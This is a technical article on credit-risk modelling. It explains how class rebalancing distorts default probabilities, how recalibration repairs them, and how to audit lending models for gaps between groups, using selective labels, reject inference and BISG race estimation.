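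Different loans need different cut-offs. A lender might gain $600 on each repaid loan and lose $5,400 on each unsecured loan that defaults, but only $2,000 on each car loan that defaults, because it can sell the car. Its cut-offs would then be 10% for unsecured loans and 23% for car loans. A lender with many products therefore needs accurate PDs even if it doesn't use them to set prices.

### What undersampling does to a PD

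Take 100 past borrowers with identical features, 10 of whom defaulted. Their PD is 10%. If the lender keeps every defaulter but only a tenth of the repayers, 10 defaulters and 9 repayers remain, and the model learns a PD of 10/19, or 53%. In general, if the lender keeps a random share β of its repaid loans, the model learns

$$p_s = \frac{p}{p + \beta(1-p)}$$

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive this from Bayes' rule and invert it to recover the original PD:

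$$p = \frac{\beta p_s}{\beta p_s - p_s + 1}$$

The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Undersampling divides every applicant's odds by β, so it leaves their ranking by risk unchanged.

To balance the classes fully, the lender sets β to the number of defaulters divided by the number of repayers, which is the odds of default in the whole portfolio. An applicant whose *p*<sub>s</sub> is 0.5 has odds of 1 after balancing and had odds of β before it, so their true PD equals the overall default rate. **A cut-off of 0.5 after full balancing therefore means refusing everyone whose risk is above average.** If 5% of borrowers default, this cut-off makes sense only for a lender that loses 19 times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan.

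A lender that has already balanced its data can either convert the PDs back or convert the cut-off. With 500 defaulters and 9,500 repayers, β is 0.053, and a cut-off of 15% on the true PD becomes 0.15/(0.15 + 0.053 × 0.85), or 77%.

All this assumes that the model learns the probabilities perfectly. Real models make errors, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that undersampling can then improve the ranking. Undersampling widens the differences between low PDs, which makes them harder to confuse, but it also leaves fewer records, so each estimate is noisier. In a simulation with 5% positives and full balancing, the benefit of wider differences outweighed the added noise for 89% of test points.

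That argument adds the noise to the PD itself. In logistic regression, the noise is in the log-odds. Undersampling shifts the log-odds without rescaling them, so its only remaining effect is the loss of data. This fits the results of van den Goorbergh and colleagues. In their simulations of 24 situations with logistic regression, undersampling never raised the median ROC-AUC and often lowered it, most of all when positives were rare and the training data small.

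### How far off the PDs are in practice

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of how far PDs are from actual default rates. Researchers sort the test records into bands by PD and average the gaps between each band's average PD and its actual default rate, weighted by the number of records in each band. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reports ECE for random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets, averaged over ten random seeds. The last two rows add Platt scaling and isotonic regression, two ways of correcting a finished model's PDs.

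| Treatment | ECE, German Credit | ECE, average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.096 | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Random oversampling | 0.109 | 0.064 |
| Random undersampling | 0.181 | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.043 | 0.025 |

German Credit is only mildly imbalanced, so balancing it changes the odds very little. On a dataset with 70 negatives per positive, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. The paper attributes this mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 records, because a model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample had the same distorted class mix, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the small training set. The formula implies that the change in class mix alone would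 give a record of average risk (1.4%) a PD of 50%.

Copying and weighting did surprisingly little harm in these tests, probably because the random forests grew their trees to full depth, until each leaf held records of only one class. Adding nineteen copies of a defaulter to a leaf that contains only defaulters doesn't change its default rate. Logistic regression doesn't sort records into leaves, so copying and weighting can still distort its probabilities.

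A much larger test comes from medicine. Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models for ten clinical prediction tasks with 605,842 patients in total, changing only the mix of classes in the training data. Full balancing lowered the median ROC-AUC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. In one task, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.038, and boosted trees trained without rebalancing scored 0.027. After undersampling, the same model scored 0.184, although its ROC-AUC was still 0.83.

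We can also use these results to check the undersampling formula. The calibration intercept is the amount researchers must add to the log-odds of a model's predictions to make them right on average. After full balancing, the formula gives an intercept of log β, where β depends only on the share of positive cases. The table compares this value with the intercepts in four of the tasks.

| Task (share of positive cases) and model | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
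|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease (11.1%), logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes (13.9%), neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes (4.0%), boosted trees | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care (4.6%), boosted trees | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The untreated models in these tasks had intercepts between −0.20 and 0.05. Undersampling shifted the intercepts about as far as the formula predicts. It did the same in three of the other six tasks, but the shift was clearly smaller than predicted in the remaining three. In two of those three, the untreated model already overestimated risk badly. The effects of oversampling and SMOTE depended much more on the model. In the table, they match the formula for logistic regression but are sometimes much smaller than predicted for boosted trees.

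Other large studies have found effects in the same direction. Intharah and colleagues describe one that developed 1,566 models on four health databases. Random oversampling and undersampling generally did not improve the ranking and led to overestimated risks. Researchers who propose new resampling methods seldom check for this problem. None of the 71 experimental studies in the survey reported a measure of calibration.

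German Credit is the only lending dataset in any of these comparisons, and it is small and old. The arithmetic of undersampling is the same in any field, but a lender would have to measure how large the errors from SMOTE are in its own models.

### Why the formula fails for SMOTE

The formula works when resampling changes the ratio of defaulters to repayers but not the distribution of features within each class. Randomly deleting repayers meets this condition, but SMOTE does not, because it adds artificial defaulters between real ones, far more densely in some regions than in others.

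Suppose a lender has 1,000 repayers and 100 defaulters and uses SMOTE to add 900 artificial defaulters. The odds of default are now ten times higher overall, so the formula divides everyone's odds by ten. The next table shows two kinds of applicant for whom this gives the wrong odds.

| | Between clusters of defaulters | At the edge of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 100 | 20 |
| Real defaulters | 2 | 10 |
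| Artificial defaulters | 60 | 40 |
| True PD | 2% | 33% |
| PD after SMOTE | 38% | 71% |
| PD after applying the formula | 6% | 20% |

The formula makes the safe applicants look three times as risky as they are and the risky ones look much safer than they are. Theoretical work that Intharah and colleagues review supports this. SMOTE's artificial records generally have a different distribution from the real minority class, and with the default settings their density falls to zero near the boundary of that class.

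When *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* applied the formula to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.026. This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because boosted trees had an ECE of 0.082 without resampling. SMOTE therefore caused only a small part of the error, and a formula that corrects only for the mix of classes could not have removed the rest.

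The formula can also give wrong probabilities after plain undersampling if the model is imperfect. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) trained random forests on undersampled data to predict wildfires in part of Alberta and converted the predictions with the formula. The total number of fires they predicted varied by more than 40% depending on the share of negatives kept and the number of features each tree could consider at a split, though neither setting should have affected it.

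The number of features matters because the formula magnifies small differences between predictions near 1. In simulated data with β at 0.03, the highest predictions from two forests were 0.984 and 0.952 before conversion, and 0.649 and 0.373 after it. In the same simulations, single trees grown to full depth overestimated the share of positives by up to 23%, and the formula does not correct this error. A lender that used a forest of such trees to forecast its total losses could be wrong by a similar margin.

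### How recalibration works

Recalibration replaces the formula with a correction learned from data. The lender uses past loans that the model did not train on, keeps their natural default rate, and fits a curve that maps the model's PDs to the actual outcomes.

Platt scaling uses logistic regression for the curve, with the model's output *s* as the only feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,s$$

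It estimates only two numbers, *a* and *b*, so it needs relatively little data. Isotonic regression assumes only that the true PD never falls as the model's PD rises. Suppose four equal groups of borrowers have model PDs of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and their actual default rates are 2%, 6%, 4% and 15%. The rate falls between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and gives both 5%. The corrected PDs are 2%, 5%, 5% and 15%. Isotonic regression can fit almost any pattern that never falls, but Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) warn in *Beta calibration* that it tends to overfit small datasets. A lender with 1,000 spare loans and a 2% default rate has only 20 defaulters to estimate the whole curve from.

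Standard Platt scaling also has the wrong functional form for correcting undersampling. Undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant, so the corrected log-odds should be a linear function of the log-odds of the model's PD, with a slope of 1. Standard Platt scaling makes them a linear function of the PD itself. In a second paper, *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford prove that it therefore cannot correct a model that has learned the undersampled data perfectly. Using the log-odds of the PD as *s* solves this problem.

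The best method depends on the errors the model makes. The same paper simulates four kinds of model, and one set of tests uses data with 2.1% positives and 100,000 records for recalibration. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the final PDs for three of the models, in percentage points. The choice of correction mattered less for the fourth model, which was nearly right on average but noisy, and its errors ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 points.

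| Correction | Perfect model | Model that pulls PDs towards 50% | Model that pushes PDs towards 0 or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling formula | 0.00 | 1.30 | 5.69 |
| Platt scaling on the PD | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Platt scaling on the log-odds | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Smooth curve on the log-odds | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The formula works perfectly for a perfect model but is the worst choice for the other two models in the table. Since the average risk is only 2.1%, an error of 5.69 percentage points would make the predicted default probabilities useless for setting prices. A smooth curve fitted to the log-odds is never far from the best option, so it is a sensible choice for a lender that doesn't know which way its model errs. Platt scaling on the log-odds was safer when there were few positives and little data for recalibration.

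### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* concludes that one recalibration step removes the damage from resampling, but Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* that it often does not. They simulated 18 situations, generated 2,000 datasets for each, and trained 30 combinations of resampling method and learning algorithm on every dataset. On average, no model trained on rebalanced data was better calibrated than the models trained without rebalancing, and recalibration seldom changed this.

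Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies recalibrated. Carriero and colleagues added one constant to the log-odds of every prediction. This is the undersampling formula with the shift estimated from data. It can correct PDs that are too high on average, but not PDs that are too high for risky applicants and too low for safe ones. At an event rate of 2%, oversampling and SMOTE made predictions too extreme in this way, and adding the constant did not correct them. Platt scaling also estimates a slope, so it can pull extreme predictions back towards the average, and isotonic regression is more flexible still.

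Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also recalibrated by adding a single constant. When 1% of cases were positive, balancing gave logistic regression a calibration intercept of −4.5 or lower. Recalibration returned it almost to zero, except in a model with 24 features that had only about 25 positives and 25 negatives left after undersampling. But SMOTE, and to a lesser extent random oversampling, also made the predictions too extreme, which adding a constant cannot correct.

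So a flexible recalibration method with enough defaulters can probably repair most of the damage from resampling, but that does not make resampling worthwhile. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so part of their improvement over the untreated models came from correcting the usual overconfidence of boosted trees. Recalibrating the untreated models might have helped them just as much.

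Platt scaling also required 30% of the training records. SMOTE had raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but after Platt scaling it fell to 0.848, so the combined procedure ranked people slightly worse than using neither method. Carriero and colleagues did find some cases where rebalancing followed by recalibration gave a small benefit, mainly random forests and support vector machines trained on undersampled data. A lender would have to check whether its own model was one of these cases.

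### One set of scores, four cut-offs

Even with perfectly calibrated PDs, the choice of cut-off can greatly change the gap between two groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and both groups would default at the stated rate within each PD band. The overall default rate is 9%, with 6.1% in group A and 11.9% in group B.

| True PD | PD after full balancing | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
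|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 500 | 200 |
| 4% | 30% | 250 | 250 |
| 10% | 53% | 150 | 250 |
| 20% | 72% | 70 | 200 |
| 40% | 87% | 30 | 100 |

The next table applies four cut-offs to the true PDs, using the $900 gain and $5,100 loss from the earlier example. The 9% cut-off gives the same refusals as a cut-off of 0.5 after full balancing.

| Cut-off | False rejection rate, A | False rejection rate, B | Approval ratio | Missed default rate, A | Missed default rate, B | Lender's profit |
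|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | $720,000 |
| 30% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.93 | 80.3% | 66.4% | $915,000 |
| 15% | 7.9% | 25.0% | 0.78 | 57.4% | 32.8% | $996,000 |
| 9% | 22.3% | 50.5% | 0.60 | 32.8% | 11.8% | $876,000 |

The scores are the same in every row. At a cut-off of 50% the lender refuses nobody, so there is no gap in false rejection rates. As the cut-off falls, the lender starts refusing applicants in bands that hold a larger share of group B's reliable borrowers than of group A's, and the gap grows from 4.9 percentage points to 28.2. (It would close again if the lender refused everyone.) The ratio between the two rates falls from 3.6 to 2.3, so reporting only the ratio would make the lower cut-off look fairer.

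This complicates any comparison of models at the usual cut-off of 0.5. Without resampling, the model in this example refuses nobody, so it appears perfectly fair. After balancing, it refuses half of the reliable borrowers in group B, although it still ranks the 2,000 applicants in the same order. To find out whether resampling itself affects the groups differently, researchers have to compare the models at equivalent cut-offs or at the same overall approval rate.

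The cost-based cut-off of 15% is the most profitable here, but its approval ratio of 0.78 is just below the usual minimum of 0.8. Balancing the data and keeping the software's default cut-off would in effect lower the cut-off to 9%, which would cost the lender $120,000. In group B, it would prevent 25 defaults but turn away 225 people who would have repaid.

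## Measuring error rates by group when defaults are few

The two-group example assumed that every applicant's true risk was known. A lender auditing a real model has to estimate each group's error rates from records of past loans, which contain few defaulters, often omit race and sex, and cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender also has to choose a measure that will reveal a gap between the groups if one exists.

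### How precisely a small group's errors can be known

Suppose the test data include 800 borrowers from one group. At a default rate of 4%, 32 of them defaulted, and the model approved 16 of those. The missed default rate is 50%, but a different sample of 32 defaulters would have given a different figure. The usual 95% interval for a rate *r* among *n* people is

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

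With *r* at 0.5 and *n* at 32, the margin is 17 percentage points either way. The same group has 768 repayers, and if the model refuses 10% of them, the margin for the false rejection rate is 2.1 points. Rates near 50% have wider margins, but even if the two rates were equal, the margin for missed defaults would be 4.9 times as wide, because the group has 24 times as many repayers as defaulters.

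A large comparison group barely reduces the margin of error for the gap in missed-default rates. Even if that group has 8,000 borrowers and 320 defaulters, the margin is still 18 points. To estimate the smaller group's rate to within 5 points, the lender would need about 384 defaulters from that group, or 9,600 borrowers. If the group has only 800 borrowers and the lender sets aside 30% of them for testing, the test set contains about ten defaulters and the margin for the group's rate grows to 31 points. Cross-validation makes more defaulters available for measuring the rate because it tests every record once.

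The formula is also unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. If the model approved 2 of the 32 defaulters, the formula would give an interval from −2% to 15%. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software offers, runs from 2% to 20%.

### Groups within groups

An audit that checks one attribute at a time can miss a problem that affects, for example, young single parents. Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Models in Credit*, looked for such gaps among 129,457 borrowers from a Spanish lender of microloans of up to €700. They trained boosted trees without the protected attributes and tested them on 30% of the loans. Their measure averages two gaps in approval rates, one among repayers and one among defaulters. They treated values between −0.10 and 0.10 as fair.

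No single attribute produced a gap outside that range. Six of the 40 comparisons that combined two attributes produced one, and five of those six involved borrowers under 25. The table shows some of the results. The margins are rough 95% margins calculated from the group sizes, on the cautious assumption that approval rates are near 50%.

| Comparison | Gap | Borrowers in the smaller group | Margin |
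|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 against older | 0.006 | 16,610 | ±0.02 |
| Under 25 against older, married borrowers only | −0.151 | 583 | ±0.07 |
| Single parents against others, under 25 only | −0.121 | 1,168 | ±0.05 |
| One or two children against none, under 25 only | −0.140 | 1,431 | ±0.05 |
| Three or more children against none, under 25 only | −0.144 | 36 | ±0.30 |

The gaps for young married borrowers, young single parents and young parents of one or two children are probably real, though none is clearly larger than 0.10. The last row is very weak evidence, because only about 11 of those 36 borrowers would have been in the test data. Kim and colleagues resampled the test data 500 times but reported only the averages, although the same runs could have given uncertainty intervals. Some gap was also likely because 48% of the young single parents defaulted, compared with 35% of all borrowers,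 and unequal default rates tend to produce unequal error rates.

This lender had an unusually high default rate. If only 4% of the 583 young married borrowers had defaulted, there would have been about 23 defaulters, seven of them in the test data.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Even if the model had the same error rate for every group, 40 comparisons at the 95% confidence level would flag two on average. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers a method for auditing many overlapping groups at once. Applied to data on 6,781 criminal defendants, the method covered every combination of race, sex and age group, and showed that a high false positive rate among Black defendants was concentrated in the younger ones. A lender with less data can choose the few most important combinations in advance and pool several years of loans for those.

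### Measures that hide a gap

In the cut-off example, the model looked perfectly fair at a cut-off of 0.5 only because it refused nobody. In *Algorithmic Fairness on Imbalanced Datasets* (2025), Yujia Chen and Raffaella Calabrese studied this problem on several public credit datasets, varying the imbalance. They found that fairness measures tied to one cut-off often understate disparities when imbalance is strong, while measures that cover the whole range of scores are more stable. They also propose a weighting that emphasises disparities in rare events. The conference archive, University of Edinburgh Business School's *Past papers*, has only an abstract, which doesn't include effect sizes or a formula for the weighting.

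But covering the whole range of scores is not enough. The next table applies five measures to the two groups from the cut-off example, both of which have perfectly calibrated PDs.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate at a cut-off of 50% | 0% | 0% |
| False rejection rate at a cut-off of 15% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Average PD of repayers | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| ROC-AUC within the group | 0.771 | 0.772 |
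| PR-AUC within the group | 0.21 | 0.28 |

ROC-AUC is practically the same in both groups, although a repayer in group B is three times as likely as one in group A to be refused at the 15% cut-off. Within-group ROC-AUC measures only how well the model ranks members of the same group against each other, so it would not change if the model doubled the predicted odds of default for everyone in group B. To find the gap without choosing a cut-off, an auditor has to compare repayers across groups. One way is to compare their average PDs. Another is to draw one repayer from each group at random and compare the two PDs. Here the repayer from group B has the higher PD 69% of the time, counting ties as half, whereas equal treatment would give 50%.

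PR-AUC is even worse because it rises with the default rate, which makes the model look better for group B, where defaults are more common. It can't be compared between groups whose default rates differ.

PR-AUC can also mislead a lender choosing between models. McDermott and colleagues, whose simulation showed PR-AUC favouring the group with more positives, also prove a version of this result. If the PDs are perfectly calibrated in the lower-risk group and its default rate is close enough to zero, the single correction to the ranking that raises PR-AUC most will almost certainly involve two members of the higher-risk group. Few real models are perfectly calibrated, however. On their real datasets, the bias closely tracked the difference between the groups' positive rates (rank correlation 0.905). Group B's default rate is only about twice group A's, so a lender might see a mild effect. ROC-AUC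 is safer for comparing models when the costs of errors are still unknown, but once the lender has a cut-off, error rates at that cut-off describe what applicants will experience.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Lenders don't observe whether refused applicants would have defaulted, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. These applicants can make up most of the data. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used samples in which Lending Club, an online lender, accepted 9.1% of applicants and Santander Consumer Bank Nordics accepted 35.2% of credit card applicants.

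An audit of the current model on approved applicants alone cannot measure false rejections. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap between groups is always zero, because a sample of approved applicants contains no rejections.

Testing a new model only on applicants the old model approved gives an error rate above zero, but that rate can be badly wrong. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants who would repay, and the old model rejected more of them in group B.

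| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers the old model approved | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, refused by the new model | 45 | 35 |
| Repayers the old model refused | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, refused by the new model | 70 | 210 |
| False rejection rate the lender sees | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| True false rejection rate | 11.5% | 24.5% |

The lender sees no gap because the old model has removed from the data the people the new model is likely to refuse.

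Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, found a bias in the same direction using 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans, or only about 67, defaulted within five months. To have an outcome for every applicant, the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the real data. They then compared average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and others. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the disparity for every method they tried. Funding in their simulation depended only on recorded features, but real loan officers may also act on information they never record, which would make the missing outcomes harder to estimate.

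Reject inference estimates whether refused applicants would have repaid. If the estimates are wrong by different amounts in different groups, they distort the fairness measures. Suppose that in one group the lender approved 500 people, of whom 460 repaid, and refused 500, of whom 300 would have repaid. The true false rejection rate is 300/760, or 39%. If the lender estimates that only 200 of the refused would have repaid, the rate appears to be 200/660, or 30%. If it counts every refused applicant as a defaulter, the rate appears to be zero. Underestimating repayment among refused applicants therefore makes the lender look fairer, and underestimating it more in a disadvantaged group narrows the apparent gap between groups.

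Tests of reject inference need a lender that has approved some applicants at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had data from Monedo, a microlender in Spain, with 39,579 ordinary approvals and 1,967 random ones. The bad rate was 39% among the ordinary approvals and 66% in the random sample. They trained models with several kinds of reject inference and tested them all on the random sample:

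| Treatment of refused applicants in training | ROC-AUC | Bad rate among the applicants the model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Reweighting gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused applicants. Parcelling sorts refused applicants into score bands and randomly marks a share of each band as bad, usually a higher share than among approved applicants with similar scores. Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method, first drops the refused applicants who are most and least like the approved ones. A logistic regression then labels the remaining ones for whom its predictions are most certain, and boosted trees train on the enlarged data. The method's advantage is statistically significant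 but modest, and the established methods hardly improve on ignoring refused applicants.

Correcting the evaluation helped much more. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's ROC-AUC from approved applicants alone, the estimate was typically off by 0.123. They reduced the error to 0.011 by adding refused applicants to the test data, drawing each one's outcome at random using the PD from an earlier model, and averaging over many draws. The procedure works with any measure, so a lender could use it to estimate false rejection rates by group. It may not work as well there, because the study did not test gaps between groups, and if the earlier model overestimated one group's risk, that error would carry over into the audit.

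Approving a small random sample of applicants gives the most trustworthy estimate of error rates, but the lender has to accept the extra defaults. Without such a sample, the lender can report the range of possible rates. In the group with 500 refusals, the false rejection rate is 0% if none of the refused applicants would have repaid and 52% if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally studies what can be learned about fairness and accuracy from such incomplete data. The approval ratio doesn't depend on repayment outcomes, so a lender that knows applicants' groups can calculate it using all applicants.

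### Estimating race from names and addresses

A lender often doesn't know which groups its applicants belong to. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race for loans other than mortgages, and public credit datasets rarely include sex or ethnicity. Researchers therefore often compare age groups instead, as *A Distributionally Robust Optimisation Approach to Fair Credit Scoring* (2024) notes.

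The standard substitute for race in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census tables to combine the frequency of a surname in each racial group with the racial make-up of the area where the applicant lives:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{surname} \mid \text{race}) \times P(\text{race} \mid \text{area})$$

Suppose 0.2% of Black Americans and 0.05% of white Americans have a certain surname, and an applicant with that name lives in an area that is 30% Black and 70% white. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the area gives 0.2 × 30 = 6 for Black and 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 6/9.5, or 63%. A later version of BISG also uses first names. BISG itself does not estimate sex.

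Regulators rely on BISG, a method that infers race from surname and location. The US Department of Justice and the CFPB used it in the case that led to a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial over racially biased lending, according to *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023).

BISG makes many mistakes about individuals. *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters. One reason is that BISG assumes surname and address are unrelated within each race, which *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) identifies as the method's key assumption. This assumption fails if, for example, people of the same race but different national origins settle in different places. The census data are also incomplete. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the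 census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. According to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), BISG also works less well for younger people, which is a problem for a lender that wants to check young minority applicants.

An auditor can use the probabilities to assign each person to one group, such as their most likely race (thresholding), or to split each person between groups (weighting). Under weighting, someone with a 63% probability of being Black counts as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a white one. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an 80% probability of being Black, another 1,000 each have a 20% probability, and everyone else is white. Suppose also that the probabilities are exactly right and that the lender approves 70% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants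 in both sets of 1,000.

| Method | Approval rate, Black applicants | Approval rate, white applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Thresholding at 50% | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
| Weighting | 76.4% | 83.6% | 7.2 points |

Weighting understates the gap because it assigns the same approval rate to Black and white applicants who have the same estimated probability of being Black. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that the usual methods are right only if race is unrelated to the outcome among applicants with the same name, address and other recorded facts. A lender that treats Black and white neighbours differently violates this condition. The paper proposes a statistical model that does not require it.

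The error can be large in real lending data. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a study of small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019 on the online marketplace Lendio. Weighting with BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points using race probabilities estimated from images. The second figure is also only an estimate, because the images are a proxy for race.

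Thresholding can make the estimated gap between groups too large or too small. A threshold of 90% would select mainly people in heavily Black areas. If lenders refuse them more often than Black applicants elsewhere, the estimated gap will be too large. *STRATA* cites a 2026 analysis in which misclassification pulled estimates for minorities towards the majority's even when overall accuracy was high.

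### A minimal audit table

The table below shows the minimum an audit should report. The figures are invented and describe a new model tested on past loans at the lender's intended cut-off, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Comparison group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Source of group membership | Self-reported | Self-reported |
| Applicants | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 84% | 63% |
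| Applicants with known outcomes | 8,000 (80%) | 800 (50%) |
| Repayers and defaulters among them | 7,680 and 320 | 768 and 32 |
| False rejection rate | 6.0% (5.5 to 6.6) | 10.0% (8.1 to 12.4) |
| Missed default rate | 45% (40 to 50) | 50% (34 to 66) |
| Average PD of repayers | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Average PD, all with known outcomes | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Actual default rate | 4.0% (3.6 to 4.5) | 4.0% (2.8 to 5.6) |

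The false rejection gap of 4 points has an interval from 1.8 to 6.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The interval for the gap in missed default rates runs from −13 to 23 points, so either group could have the higher rate. It is also unclear whether the model overestimates the smaller group's risk, because the group's average PD of 4.9% lies within the interval for its actual default rate. The most worrying figures are the approval ratio of 0.75 and the share of known outcomes, which is only 50% in the smaller group. If many of the 800 applicants in that group with unknown outcomes would have repaid, the true gap in false rejections could be much wider than 4 points. To find out, the lender would have to approve some of them at random.

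## What rebalancing does to different groups

An audit can find a gap in error rates between two groups but not its cause. If the lender rebalanced its training data because defaults were rare, the rebalancing may have created part of the gap or hidden part of it. Some experiments found that rebalancing with SMOTE widened gaps between men and women, while others found that it narrowed them.

### Four ways to change a gap

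The simplest effect of rebalancing is more refusals, because it raises every PD while the software's cut-off stays at 0.5. In the earlier example with four cut-offs, refusing more applicants changed the gap between the groups without changing the ranking. The gap can grow on one measure and shrink on another. Lowering the cut-off from 15% to 9% widened the gap in false rejection rates from 17.1 to 28.2 percentage points, but narrowed the gap in missed default rates from 24.6 to 21.0. Researchers could therefore report the same change as harming group B or as making the model fairer.

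Rebalancing also changes how much of the training data comes from each group. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted, and group B makes up 30% of the borrowers but 50% of the defaulters. If the lender copies defaulters' records at random until there are 9,500 of them, as many as there are non-defaulters, group B's share of the training data rises from 30% to about 39%.

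| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 6,750 | 2,750 | 28.9% |
| Defaulters before copying | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| All records before | 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Defaulters after copying | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| All records after | 11,500 | 7,500 | 39.5% |

Random undersampling gives the same result. About 145 of the 500 repayers it keeps would come from group B, which would then supply 395 of the 1,000 records.

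Copying defaults raises the default rate in the training data to 63.3% in group B and 41.3% in group A, widening the gap from 4.8 to 22 percentage points. But it multiplies the odds of default by 19 in both groups, so group B's odds are still about 2.5 times group A's, and a model that fits both groups well learns the same relative risk as before. Copying can change what the model learns about relative risk when it can't fit both groups well. For example, a simple logistic regression has one weight for income. If income predicts default differently in group B, copying pulls that weight towards group B's pattern, which could easily help group B's reliable borrowers.

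Whether rebalancing raises or lowers a group's share of the data depends on who belongs to the rare class, and lending data differ in this respect from the data that fairness researchers use most. In Adult, a set of US census records, the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, so the rare outcome is the good one. Women are 33% of the people in Adult but only 15% of the high earners, according to counts in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022). Balancing the classes would cut women's share of the data to 27%. *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (Wang, Saxena and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in a bank's marketing data. Random oversampling added 11,788 records of customers who had accepted an offer, and only 15% of these came from the disadvantaged group. In German Credit the rare class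 is bad payers, and balancing would raise the share of people recorded as women only slightly, from 31% to 32.5%.

SMOTE can also mix the groups by creating a record between a male and a female defaulter who are neighbours. If the data store sex as 0 or 1, the new record could have a sex of 0.4. The version of SMOTE for categories avoids this by taking the most common value among the neighbours, but that reduces small groups' share of the artificial records. Suppose 30% of defaulters are women and the sex of a defaulter's five neighbours is random. At least three of the five will be women only 16% of the time, so only 16% of the artificial defaulters will be women. A model that uses sex would then underestimate women's risk relative to men's. Leaving sex out of the model doesn't prevent the mixing, since the other features still come from both people. The effect on a group then depends on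 which real borrowers the artificial defaulters resemble. If many resemble group B's reliable borrowers, the model will refuse more of those borrowers.

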